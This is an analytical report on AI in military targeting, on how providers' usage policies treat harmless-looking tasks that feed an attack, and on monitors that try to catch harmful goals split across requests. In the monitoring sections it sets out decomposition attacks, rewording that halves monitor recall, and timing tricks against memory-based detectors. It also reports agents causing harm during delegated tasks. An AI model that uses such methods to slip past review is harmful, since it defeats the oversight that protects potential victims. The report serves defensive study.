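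According to +972 Magazine, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and officers set the threshold above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list had 37,000 names. One officer said that they lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, and that the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers when they defined a Hamas operative more broadly. Both changes could add people to the list without new evidence against them.

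The officers also said the military approved wide use of Lavender after checking several hundred of its selections and finding 90% of them correct. If that rate had held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that the military uses no AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It says analysts must independently verify that every target is lawful. It also told The Washington Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

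The denial that any system makes such predictions is hard to reconcile with Israeli officers' public statements. In a 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or a system using the same technology. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the military also does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

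The evidence on human checks is more mixed. Kahn and colleagues, citing The Washington Post's investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The Post found that vetting could take from three minutes to five hours. But its sources said that the military had cut the corroboration required for Lavender's predictions from two pieces of human intelligence to one, and that some poorly trained soldiers skipped it altogether. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

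Lavender is also an imperfect precedent for commercial AI, because a state built it for this purpose and supplied it with mass surveillance data, and nobody had to disguise what it was for. The effect of the ranking does carry over. If the officers' accounts are right, the list and its threshold largely determined who was attacked, even though a person approved each strike.

### How far people defer to a machine

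Approval is a weaker safeguard if people tend to accept whatever the machine recommends, which psychologists call automation bias. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested for it with 558 people in two simulations of drone warfare. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to remember which mark had appeared on one of them. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. In those cases, their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% and from 65% to 41%, although the robot had warned them that it could be wrong.

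Participants could not check their answers, which probably made them more willing to give way. They were not soldiers, and the researchers say the task does not resemble how militaries identify targets.

Kahn and colleagues used a task that people could check. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who did the same task. In the easier rounds, everyone could compare the aircraft with a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%, but those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups raised the estimates to 8.3% and 18.2%. Both groups also stuck with a wrong answer despite correct advice in about 45%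 of trials. Rejecting correct advice can be just as deadly, as it was in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that their combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on moral dilemmas in the military, also found scepticism. No participant who received the AI's advice mentioned following it blindly, and one called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". People who think this way might resist an AI's recommendation to attack, yet rely on an AI to select the reports they read.

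None of these experiments tests that kind of reliance. In each, people saw a case and received advice they could reject, but a ranking gives no advice about what it leaves out. Kahn and colleagues say that their design could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system did not alert them. People also need to know that a machine was involved before they can be sceptical of it. According to The Washington Post, the Israeli military's intelligence reports did not show senior commanders whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person.

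### Arguments that the contribution is small

The most common objection is that a person still decides. Human Rights Watch, though highly critical of the Israeli systems, agrees that they are not autonomous weapons, because a human makes and carries out each decision to attack. That person is responsible for the decision and has a chance to stop a bad strike, but the analysis can still have considerable influence because it presents the options the person chooses from. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, accepts that human approval provides a level of supervision but says the people involved still come to rely on AI to choose the targets.

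Summarising public sources can be dangerous even though it reveals no secrets, because someone's home address, daily route and political views are more dangerous together than apart. In a statement on military uses of its models, Anthropic warns that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of a person's life. The Twitter users in its location test had published every clue themselves. Critics' point that such summaries reveal no secrets matters where the danger lies in a particular fact, such as a password.

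The availability of other tools is a better argument, at least for limiting what a single provider can be expected to prevent. Kimi K3 nearly matched the leading models on easier account-linking tasks, and Israel built its own systems. If one company refuses a request, a capable attacker may lose only some time or accuracy. The refusal matters more when the attacker cannot run a good model independently, or when the task is hard, since Kimi K3 fell behind on harder tasks. Anthropic also expects shortages of equipment and materials to hold back many of the actors who gain analytical help.

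The same skills also serve rescue, journalism and the investigation of war crimes. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found that the Israeli military had apparently published operational data by mistake in the code of its evacuation website. The data covered 620 blocks of Gaza and included population figures, troop presence and the number of attacks. The organisation mapped the troop data and showed that it matched the Israeli advance as of mid-November 2023. The Washington Post's reporting on Gaza, a Pulitzer Prize finalist, included an investigation that used satellite images to document mass demolitions. A provider that refused to help people extract, compare and map such information would obstruct this work too. That is a strong reason not to ban these tasks outright, but it doesn't reduce what an attacker gains from them.

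## What do usage policies prohibit when a task is part of something larger?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all prohibit some work that only contributes to an attack, but they define it differently. Some rules depend on what a text contains, and others on what the customer is doing, why and for whom, or on the larger system the work will become part of. In the two-client example, only rules about purpose or identity can distinguish the flood-relief agency from the group planning attacks.

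### The current policies

Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, is the most detailed of the four, with 15 sections of prohibitions that apply to every customer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, consist mostly of short phrases such as "weapons development, procurement, or use". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024 and does not mention weapons. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is undated and covers models that anyone can download. Its wording on military use and espionage is almost the same as in Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*. Meta also offers newer models through an online service with a separate acceptable use policy.

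Anthropic revised its policy after a year of cases like those in its September report. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications based on misuse it had seen in areas including weapons development and surveillance. The weapons section, for example, now explicitly covers software and components (Cornelißen, *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, 2026). Anthropic had already banned the people in those cases under the older text, so the new wording mainly helps customers understand what is prohibited.

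The prohibitions fall into five types, although some clauses combine two or more.

| What the rule depends on | Example | Can it tell the two clients apart? | What a reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Google: content that facilitates terrorism | No, because the texts are identical | What the text contains |
| Activity | Anthropic: tracking people without their consent | No, because both do the same thing | What the customer is doing |
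| Purpose | Anthropic: compiling dossiers in order to harm someone | Yes | Why the customer wants the work |
| Identity | Anthropic: supporting violent extremist groups | Yes, if the group is known | Who the customer is and whom they work for |
| Contribution to a system | Anthropic: building targeting software for weapons | Rarely, because the same component can serve both | What the work will become part of |

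### Rules about content and activity

Many of Google's prohibitions concern "generating or distributing content". This wording works well for a phishing email, which a reviewer can recognise by reading it. The attackers' briefing also breaks Google's rule, because it facilitates violence once they act on it, but a reviewer can't tell this from the text, which is the same as the relief agency's.

Rules against an activity apply whatever the customer's reasons for it. Anthropic prohibits tracking a person without consent through their location, movements, communications or associations, and gives "battlefield management" as one example. As Cornelißen points out, the rule covers analyzing stored records as well as live tracking, so it applies equally to a customer who searches old chat logs to follow someone and one who watches a live map. Reviewers can often see such activity in the requests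 themselves, which makes the rule easier to enforce than one about motives.

As long as the field reports cover only settlements, this rule probably affects neither client, because Anthropic allows aggregated analysis that does not serve a prohibited purpose. But if the relief agency starts searching the reports for missing families, it is tracking particular people who have not consented. Anthropic's exceptions include journalism, authorised security research and apps that users have opted into, but not rescue. A sensible reviewer would allow the search, but only by considering its purpose, which this clause does not make relevant.

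Meta's rule for Llama 4 is even broader. It prohibits assisting "in the planning or development" of activities that could kill or injure people, such as warfare, espionage and the operation of "transportation technologies". The attackers would break it with their first translation. Sending boats into floodwater could also kill or injure people, so the rule, read literally, prohibits the relief agency's briefing too. Meta presumably doesn't intend this, but the clause doesn't distinguish rescues from attacks.

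### Rules about purpose and identity

A rule based on purpose would clearly separate the clients if the reviewer knew what each of them wanted. Anthropic prohibits compiling dossiers "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". The same dossier might otherwise be research for a biography. Another clause prohibits building profiles of people to sell or disclose to others without the subjects' agreement, if this is "in furtherance of" any use the policy prohibits. Of the clauses in the four policies, this one comes closest to prohibiting a harmless step because it is part of a harmful whole. But it covers only personal data that the customer passes on, so it does not cover a list of bridges.

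The attackers' list of sites still breaks Anthropic's rule against facilitating violence against people or property, and OpenAI's against "terrorism or violence". The problem is finding out what the list is for. A customer's explanation is weak evidence, as the cover story in the 2025 espionage campaign showed. Other documents the customer asks for may be better evidence.

OpenAI also requires customers to get its approval before they use its services for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes". Under this rule, a reviewer doesn't have to show that a briefing will hurt anyone, only that it is intelligence work and that the customer has no approval. The directed-energy briefings in Anthropic's report would be a fairly easy case. But the policy does not define intelligence purposes, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a shipping company that does similar work when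 it summarises reports of unrest near its ports.

Rules about who the customer is can make the purpose of a task irrelevant. Anthropic prohibits "material support" for organisations or individuals associated with violent extremism or terrorism. If a reviewer knows that the customer belongs to such a group, translating the group's field reports arguably counts as support, even if the reports look harmless. The rule is much less useful against a new group with no public record, or one that uses a front company. It could also affect a relief agency that has to deal with an armed group to reach people under the group's control.

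Anthropic's restrictions on supported regions are simpler to apply, but they exclude honest customers along with dishonest ones. Providers also relax their rules based on who the customer is. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions case by case, Anthropic can agree on different restrictions with government customers, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites researchers and government agencies to contact the company about uses of Llama that its policy prohibits.

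### Rules about contributing to a larger system

Anthropic prohibits developing or operating software or components for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". This covers a module even if it does not itself fire a weapon. The air-defence targeting suite from the September report fits this description well. Anthropic has similar rules against building tools for prohibited surveillance and against contributing to the infrastructure of deceptive campaigns. Such rules are valuable because banning a user later does not disable a tool that has already been built.

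The two clients' requests end in a briefing rather than a tool, and a written list of sites probably does not count as a "component" of a weapon. The attackers would more clearly break the general rule against facilitating violence. If both clients asked for software to rank the sites instead, they might receive identical code. A reviewer would then have to decide whether the code was "for" a weapon, which again depends on its purpose.

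The most thorough rule about contribution in any of the four policies concerns training competing models, not violence. OpenAI prohibits customers from using its models or their outputs to help train such models, and lists the preparatory jobs this covers, such as labelling, filtering and selecting data. The rule applies to someone who does this work for another party, even if they never train the model themselves, and to outputs that somebody later uses this way. OpenAI also lists what remains allowed, including research, software development and benchmarking.

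If OpenAI had written its weapons rule like the rule on competing models, customers would know whether sorting reports for somebody else's attack violated it. Training a competing model is easier to define than preparing an attack, because the steps are fairly standard and the result is a recognisable product. Still, the rule shows that a provider can prohibit early contributions to a larger project without prohibiting all work of that kind. It doesn't solve the problem of evidence, because a customer who labels data for a competitor may look just like one who labels it for internal research.

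### Whether the customer must know about the harm

Suppose the attackers hire a freelance translator who uses an AI system to translate the field reports and believes the client is a news agency. The translator has not broken a rule against compiling dossiers "in order to" harm someone, because they don't intend any harm. Anthropic's rule against facilitating violence doesn't require intent, so the translator may have broken it unknowingly.

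The policies do not settle whether a violation has to be intentional or knowing. Anthropic uses the word "intentionally" in a few places, such as its rule against bypassing guardrails. A lawyer might conclude that the other rules don't require intent, but the difference could also be a drafting accident. Meta is similarly inconsistent, starting its section on deception with "intentionally" but not its section on dangerous activities. According to ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of companies' terms, the terms for Meta's online service prohibit developers from "knowingly" enabling their users to break the rules. But they also make developers responsible for their users' compliance, apparently even when the developers don't know about a violation.

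AI agents make this more pressing. Anthropic holds customers responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Cornelißen infers that a customer cannot escape blame by saying the agent acted on its own. That seems right for a customer who gives an agent a harmful goal and lets it divide up the work, but it is harsher on a customer whose agent accepts a harmless-looking task from someone else's agent.

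A knowledge requirement would protect the freelancer, but it would also let every attacker claim ignorance, which a provider could seldom disprove. Without that requirement, milder responses to violations can still reduce the harm to the freelancer. According to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic's November revision added warnings and limits to its earlier list of responses, which were throttling, suspension and termination. Anthropic could therefore stop the translations and warn the freelancer without closing the account.

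### How close the contribution must be

The four policies use many words for indirect involvement, including "facilitate", "support", "contribute to" and "assist", but none defines these words or sets a threshold, such as requiring that the help be substantial. Read literally, a ban on facilitating violence would cover a customer who translates a bus timetable that an attacker then uses to reach the target. No provider is likely to enforce the rule that strictly, so reviewers must be applying some threshold that customers can't see.

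Anthropic's rules on policing prohibit customers from using its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or prosecute, but allow police and courts to use them for legal research and analysis. Police could therefore have a model summarize the relevant law, but arguably not rank suspects, because a ranking could suggest whom to investigate. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), exceptions in its earlier rules for back-office tools and analytical applications had sometimes made it difficult to understand which uses were permitted.

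Anthropic has a different rule for decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and medical treatment. A qualified person must review an AI recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. But Anthropic exempts "internal drafting, research, summarization, or analysis" that is not the final recommendation. This makes sense for a loan, because a qualified person still reviews the recommendation that the analysis leads to.

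The same exemption would be a poor model for a rule about attacks. Almost everything the two clients request is drafting, summarising or analysis, and in the attackers' case the person who makes the final decision is the one planning the harm. Anthropic's exemption covers only the review and disclosure requirements, so the prohibitions on violence and weapons still apply.

### Whether separate requests can add up to a violation

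The four policies prohibit "using" a service for certain purposes, without specifying whether a use is one request, one session or a year of work. In ordinary English a use can last for months, and Anthropic's investigators already look across sessions and accounts. But none of the policies specifies how far back a reviewer may look, or whether requests that are harmless separately can together violate a policy.

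Some clauses address evasion. Anthropic prohibits customers from creating multiple accounts to avoid detection or get around its guardrails, and this appears to apply even if every request is harmless. The same clause prohibits coordinating "malicious activity" across accounts, but a reviewer must first establish that the activity is malicious. The clause does not mention splitting work between sessions of a single account. Anthropic's rule against intentionally bypassing guardrails might cover that, and so might OpenAI's rule against "circumventing our safeguards".

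These rules apply to the Iranian malware developer who spread fragmented requests over 16 organisations, and they don't prohibit honest division of labour, because it involves no evasion. But they also don't cover the attackers in the two-client example, who don't need to spread their requests over accounts or sessions.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on how the company enforces its rules, states that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a customer's account. This rule considers conduct over time, but it depends on the number of violations, and a reviewer who judged the six requests in the example separately might find none.

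Meta's rules now extend to what customers do after their last request. The July 2026 terms of its online service covered prohibited uses of the service, and the August version also covers prohibited uses of its outputs, according to ConductAtlas's comparison. A customer who innocently obtains a briefing and later uses it to plan an attack would now break the terms, assuming the separate acceptable use policy prohibits the attack. Meta may keep customers' content for abuse reviews, but that content won't show what a customer does with a briefing elsewhere.

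Meta has even less to review when people run Llama on their own computers, so it would normally have to learn of a violation from somebody else. The Llama 4 policy provides an email address for reporting violations. It also prohibits using Llama with other models or tools designed for unlawful or harmful conduct, which could cover an attacker who divides a job between models.

Resellers create the opposite problem, because one account can contain requests from many unrelated people. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) newly requires companies to get approval before they resell direct access to its models. This should help OpenAI identify accounts that it can't judge as one customer's work, at least when the reseller is honest enough to apply.

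Providers have a reason to keep some of these details private. If a company announced that it reviewed the past 30 days of activity, attackers would know how long to wait between requests. But secrecy also keeps honest customers from predicting which of their tasks a reviewer will judge together. For example, a consultancy that maps flood damage for a charity and road access for an army can't know whether a reviewer will treat the two projects as one.

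The amount of evidence a provider requires also matters, because reviewers usually have to infer purpose from a pattern of requests. Rijo found that Anthropic used to threaten action if it "learn[ed]" of a violation, and now does so if it "suspect[s]" one. Google notifies customers of violations it has confirmed, and OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it "reasonably believe[s]" this is necessary to protect people. Under its older wording, Anthropic might have had to wait for clear evidence of what the attackers intended. It can now act on a suspicious pattern, but the relief agency's requests form the same pattern. OpenAI and Google both offer appeals, in which the agency could explain what its briefing was for. The attackers could give the same explanation, so the reviewer would need a way to check it.

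## Can automated review detect a purpose spread over many requests?

Automated review can detect some purposes spread over many requests, as long as the system has a record of the earlier requests and the pieces stand out when reviewed together. In tests, the better monitors catch between three-quarters and nearly all of the attacks. But the tests contain many attackers, whereas almost all real accounts are probably harmless, so the same monitors could flag thousands of honest customers for each attacker they find. A monitor gets no evidence from requests that honest and harmful customers send equally often, however many it processes.

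### What a review of single requests misses

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, April 2026) tested four guard models on 2,653 harmful computer tasks, each divided into steps that look legitimate by themselves. It gave each model the first step, then the first two, and so on. No model flagged more than 5% of the first steps, but a reviewer who saw only a harmless-looking first step should usually let it pass.

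Even with every step in view, the best model, Llama Guard 3, flagged only 27% of the complete tasks, and three versions of another model, Qwen3Guard, flagged 15 to 17%. Missing context therefore explains only part of the failure. The largest Qwen3Guard has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest but did no better, so Feng and colleagues suspect the training data. A model trained to recognise harmful sentences may miss a harmful plan made up of ordinary ones. All the tasks were harmful, so the test doesn't show how often these models would flag honest work.

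The models that receive the pieces rarely refuse them either. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral-sounding questions and put them to eight models. On average, the models refused 3% of the questions outright and another 7% in part. GPT-5.2 partially refused most often, on 19% of the questions, but its answers were still among the more useful ones once another model had combined them.

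In Isak and Dressman's experiment, splitting the task across separate sessions doubled the average success rate compared with a single prompt. The rate did not rise for every model, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced none of the incendiary weapon's components in any of its runs. The researchers describe their threshold for success as a convention, and a different threshold would change the results.

Some pieces of a harmful task are so ordinary that nobody could reasonably refuse them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the person who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. Among other questions, the perpetrator asked ChatGPT whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

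### How agents lose context without an attacker

An AI agent can also fail to see the harm in a task when the user isn't hiding anything. In many systems, one agent, called the orchestrator, divides a job into subtasks and hands them to other agents. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested how this affects safety on 300 computer tasks. Every instruction was innocent, but the danger lay in what the agent encountered or in the result of the task. A link might lead to a phishing page, or a document that the agent had to forward might contain passwords. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of the tasks. When it took its subtasks from a GPT-5 orchestrator, that figure rose to 92.7%.

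To test whether dividing the tasks was responsible, the researchers took 43 tasks that Claude had refused when working alone but that the two-agent system had never refused. Claude caused harm on 27.9% of these tasks when given the original instructions again, and on 79.1% when given the orchestrator's subtasks joined into one list. The trouble was that the orchestrator had left out the user's intention when it wrote the subtasks, not that they arrived separately, since Claude could see them all at once. Asking Claude to work out the intention from the list and write a new instruction didn't help, and the harm rate was 86.1%. The researchers had picked tasks on which the two set-ups behaved differently, so the gap would be smaller on typical tasks.

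The orchestrator also refused more often when it had to delegate in larger pieces. On a sample of 80 tasks, it refused 5 when each piece could contain at most two steps, and 15 when it had to hand over the whole job as a single subtask. Writing out the full plan seems to have made the danger easier to recognise. The timing of refusals also suggests this, since Claude models that refused nearly always did so at the first step.

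One remedy might be to pass the user's original request along with every subtask. Another is to monitor the orchestrator, which Pramod and colleagues call the natural place to watch because its record contains all the subtasks. Both depend on who runs the orchestrator. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers had built the framework that divided the work, so they controlled how much information each instance of Claude received.

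### A monitor that rereads the conversation

The most direct defence within one conversation is a monitor that rereads the whole conversation whenever something new arrives. In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues at Oxford published a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts for testing such monitors. In some, a user pursues a harmful goal through 3 to 13 requests, while others contain comparable harmless work. The benchmark also covers attacks in which a tool or web page gives the agent a harmful instruction. At each check, the monitor gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the operator sets the minimum score that counts as a flag.

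The researchers measure how well a monitor separates harmful from harmless transcripts using AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless cases flagged as the operator varies the threshold for flagging. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

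The table shows the results for decomposition with the open-weight model Gemma 4 as the monitor. In the last two columns, the false-positive rate is capped at 10%.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Attacks flagged | Attacks flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging the requests together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
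| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that a first step quotes from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Rereading earlier messages helps, but a monitor that sees only the latest message already does surprisingly well, probably because many of the requests are not really harmless. Pramod and colleagues found that the agent often did something concretely harmful several requests before it reached the final goal. The six requests in the two-client example contain no such step, so a monitor's score on this benchmark overstates how well it would do on them.

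The "right time" runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one of 21 early flags the researchers examined, the conversation so far contained nothing harmful. An early flag is better than a late one for stopping an attack, but a customer cut off at that point may not have broken any rule yet, and a reviewer would have little evidence to uphold the decision. The timing scores in the table are also on the high side, because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. Fixing it beforehand lowered Gemma's scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

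The monitors also often failed to distinguish harmful requests from harmful behaviour by the agent. The researchers made versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, and most of the monitoring models still flagged 28 to 48% of them. A provider may want to know which customers make harmful requests, but it gains little by interrupting a conversation in which the model has already refused.

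The benchmark is limited evidence about real attackers because Gemma wrote all the agent's messages and simulated the tools, and nobody in the main tests was trying to evade the monitor.

Rereading also takes a lot of compute, because the amount of text to read grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. For a conversation of 72 messages of equal length, a monitor that reads each message once reads 72 messages. If it rereads the whole conversation after every message, it reads $1 + 2 + \dots + 72 = 2{,}628$, or about 37 times as many. An operator can reduce the compute by running the monitor only after the agent's own messages, or by using a smaller model. On decomposition, a model with only 2 billion parameters reached an AUC of at least 0.90.

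*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that updates a running memory with each new fragment of text, so it doesn't have to reread earlier text. The monitor, built at the company Reflection AI, is a small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations. A monitor that used Kimi K3 to read the text detected 72.7%. With 64 simultaneous users and one additional graphics processor, the classifier slowed the main model's output by 0.6%.

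Those figures cover only computer-security misuse, and they probably leave out the hardest cases, because Alfano and colleagues used an AI judge to label the passages and did not score the monitor on those where the judge's answers pointed to different verdicts. The classifier's memory also covers only a single conversation, so nothing carries over when a customer starts a new session.

### Remembering earlier sessions

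Researchers call a defence "stateful" if it keeps information about a customer from one request or session to the next. Brown and colleagues built a set of test questions, the Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, to measure whether this helps. They generated 4,800 candidate questions about dangerous biology and kept the 50 that weak models got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and strong models without that training answered consistently. They also made a set of questions about computer security. An attacker's model then split the questions into pieces.

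Llama Guard 3, applied to one piece at a time, barely distinguished these pieces from the pieces of permitted biology questions. Its AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the attacks it would face raised the AUC to 0.76 for the pieces and 0.89 for jailbreaks. The pieces were still much harder to recognise, and a defender would rarely have such good examples.

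The first stateful defence tried was a rolling window, in which a classifier reads a customer's most recent requests, up to about 100. This worked when roughly half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but not when many harmless requests pushed the harmful ones out of the window.

Their second defence replaces the most recent requests with the most suspicious ones:

1. A guard model scores each request by itself.
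2. The system keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests from the customer's whole history.
3. When a new request arrives, a second model reads the kept requests together and decides whether the customer is harmful.

The researchers tested this on simulated histories of 10 to 400 requests. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but with the smaller Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Memory seems to help most when the model reading it can reason well about its contents. The system needs little extra storage or compute, since it stores a few requests and makes one extra model call. However, mixing in harmless requests still raised the false-positive rate considerably for every classifier they tested.

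This design also depends on how suspicious each request looks alone, and decomposition makes each request look harmless. In a busy account, a request to merge duplicate place names would probably never reach the top 30.

Liao and colleagues look for related requests instead of suspicious ones. Ordinary search software would have trouble finding these, because the parts of a project can have little in common. Someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The researchers trained a small model to recognise requests that serve the same goal even when their subjects differ. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the past requests that seem most related, and a guard model judges them together with the new one.

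With one retrieved request, a guard model based on Llama 3.1 caught 50% of the harmful goals. With five, it caught 77%, and 91% of the cases it flagged were harmful. Better retrieval alone would not have improved the catch rate much, because the model still caught only 78% when it was given five requests that all belonged to the same goal.

The researchers also hid the pieces among 50,000 real requests to a chatbot. The system's first result came from the right goal 96% of the time, so a large volume of unrelated traffic was not much of an obstacle. Adding requests that resembled the pieces but served other goals reduced the figure to 77%. With these look-alikes and some competing goals in the collection, the five retrieval models they tested found a correct match for only 51 to 62% of requests from harmful goals, compared with 88 to 96% of requests from harmless ones.

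If relief agencies and attackers do similar work, a provider should expect their requests to look alike. Liao and colleagues also warn that the system may retrieve unrelated requests from an honest customer and combine them into what looks like a harmful plan. They present the method as a way to choose cases for review, not as a complete defence, partly because it requires a searchable history of private conversations.

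A monitor with memory can also miss attacks that have been reworded. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) reports that the recall of two monitors built on language models, meaning the share of attacks they caught, fell by roughly half when another model rewrote the sessions to look less suspicious. The monitors and the rewriter were all Claude models, so the loss might differ with other models.

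### An inventory of what each account has obtained

Isak and Dressman's own detector, which is also called Magnet, keeps track of what a customer has received. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a model reads only the AI's outputs and marks which of these components they contain. The result is a row of ones and zeros, $v_j$ for session $j$, with one position per component. The account's inventory is

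$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n,$$

where $\lor$ means "or", so a component counts as obtained if any session supplied it. The system flags the account when its inventory contains a chosen share of the components of any attack. Harmless sessions in between can't dilute the inventory, and asking for the same thing twice adds nothing. A cover story is also less useful, since it changes the request more than the product.

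The researchers compared Magnet with two alternatives on 336 scenarios, a mix of attacks, failed attacks and ordinary chatbot conversations. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Judges an account's 20 most suspicious messages together | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet's inventory | about 95% | 75.0% |

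Magnet's precision in the table follows from its recall and its published F1 score of 84.0%, a measure that combines the two.

Most of the improvement comes from having any memory across sessions. If about half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet's lead of three percentage points over the second detector amounts to about five cases. Isak and Dressman argue that Magnet is also more robust. When they repeated the messages of one attack session 25 times to crowd out the others, the second detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But the results in between were uneven, and with 15 repetitions the second detector had higher recall, at 71% against 62%. The inventory is a promising design, but this test doesn't show that it is much better than a simpler memory.

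Magnet can only recognise attacks that an expert has already broken down into components, and Isak and Dressman tested it on only two attacks. They also assumed that the attacker uses one account. The main difficulty for honest customers is that an inventory never shrinks. A web-design agency that builds login pages and drafts emails for its clients would soon have several components of a phishing kit in its inventory. A provider could let old entries expire, but a patient attacker could then avoid detection by spacing out requests.

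The inventory wouldn't distinguish the flood-relief agency from the group planning attacks either. If the experts listed "ranked list of sites" as a component of an attack, the system would record that component for both.

### Summaries of summaries

A human reviewer can weigh clues that an expert didn't list, but nobody has time to read everything a busy account has produced. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic condenses this material for its reviewers. In one example, a customer asks Claude to click a button on a website. The customer might be testing the site or running a click farm, which uses fake clicks to defraud advertisers, and only the pattern of clicks would show which.

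The system works in four stages:

1. A model condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of words and images, into a summary of a few hundred words that covers the user's apparent intention and any real-world results.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one customer, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with references to typical interactions.
3. The report assigns a level of harm, which determines whether a person looks at it.
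4. The reviewer reads the report. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer then checks the interactions it refers to and a random sample of others.

The model's instructions describe known harms, but it must also flag anything else that is clearly harmful. In one case, the system flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, which the instructions had not specifically mentioned and a fixed list of harms would have missed.

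Anthropic's staff compared summaries of individual interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. Sumers and colleagues call the overall reports highly reliable but say their quality is harder to measure, and they publish no detection rate or false-positive rate. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), an outside study, found that the same technique improved monitoring of agents that operate a computer, with a larger gain for the stronger of two monitoring models.

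A summary can lose the one detail that reveals the purpose. In the case involving religious figures in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the summary "translates and formats articles about clergy" would have been accurate but would have omitted the template's space for recording leverage over each person.

### Why most flags would fall on harmless accounts

All these tests contain far more attackers than a provider would meet in practice. The effect of this is easiest to see by calculating how much a series of mildly suspicious requests reveals. Suppose that 1 account in 100,000 is harmful, and that each request in a series is 1.5 times as likely to come from a harmful account as from a harmless one. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, the odds that the account is harmful after $n$ of them are

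$$\frac{1}{99{,}999} \times 1.5^{\,n}.$$

After 12 requests, the odds are about 130 to 99,999, since $1.5^{12}$ is about 130, which gives a probability of 0.13%. The table continues the calculation and adds a second series in which harmful and harmless accounts are equally likely to send each request.

| Number of requests | Probability if each is 1.5 times likelier from a harmful account | Probability if each is equally likely from both |
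|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 12 | 0.13% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 3.2% | 0.001% |
| 29 | 56% | 0.001% |
| 40 | 99% | 0.001% |

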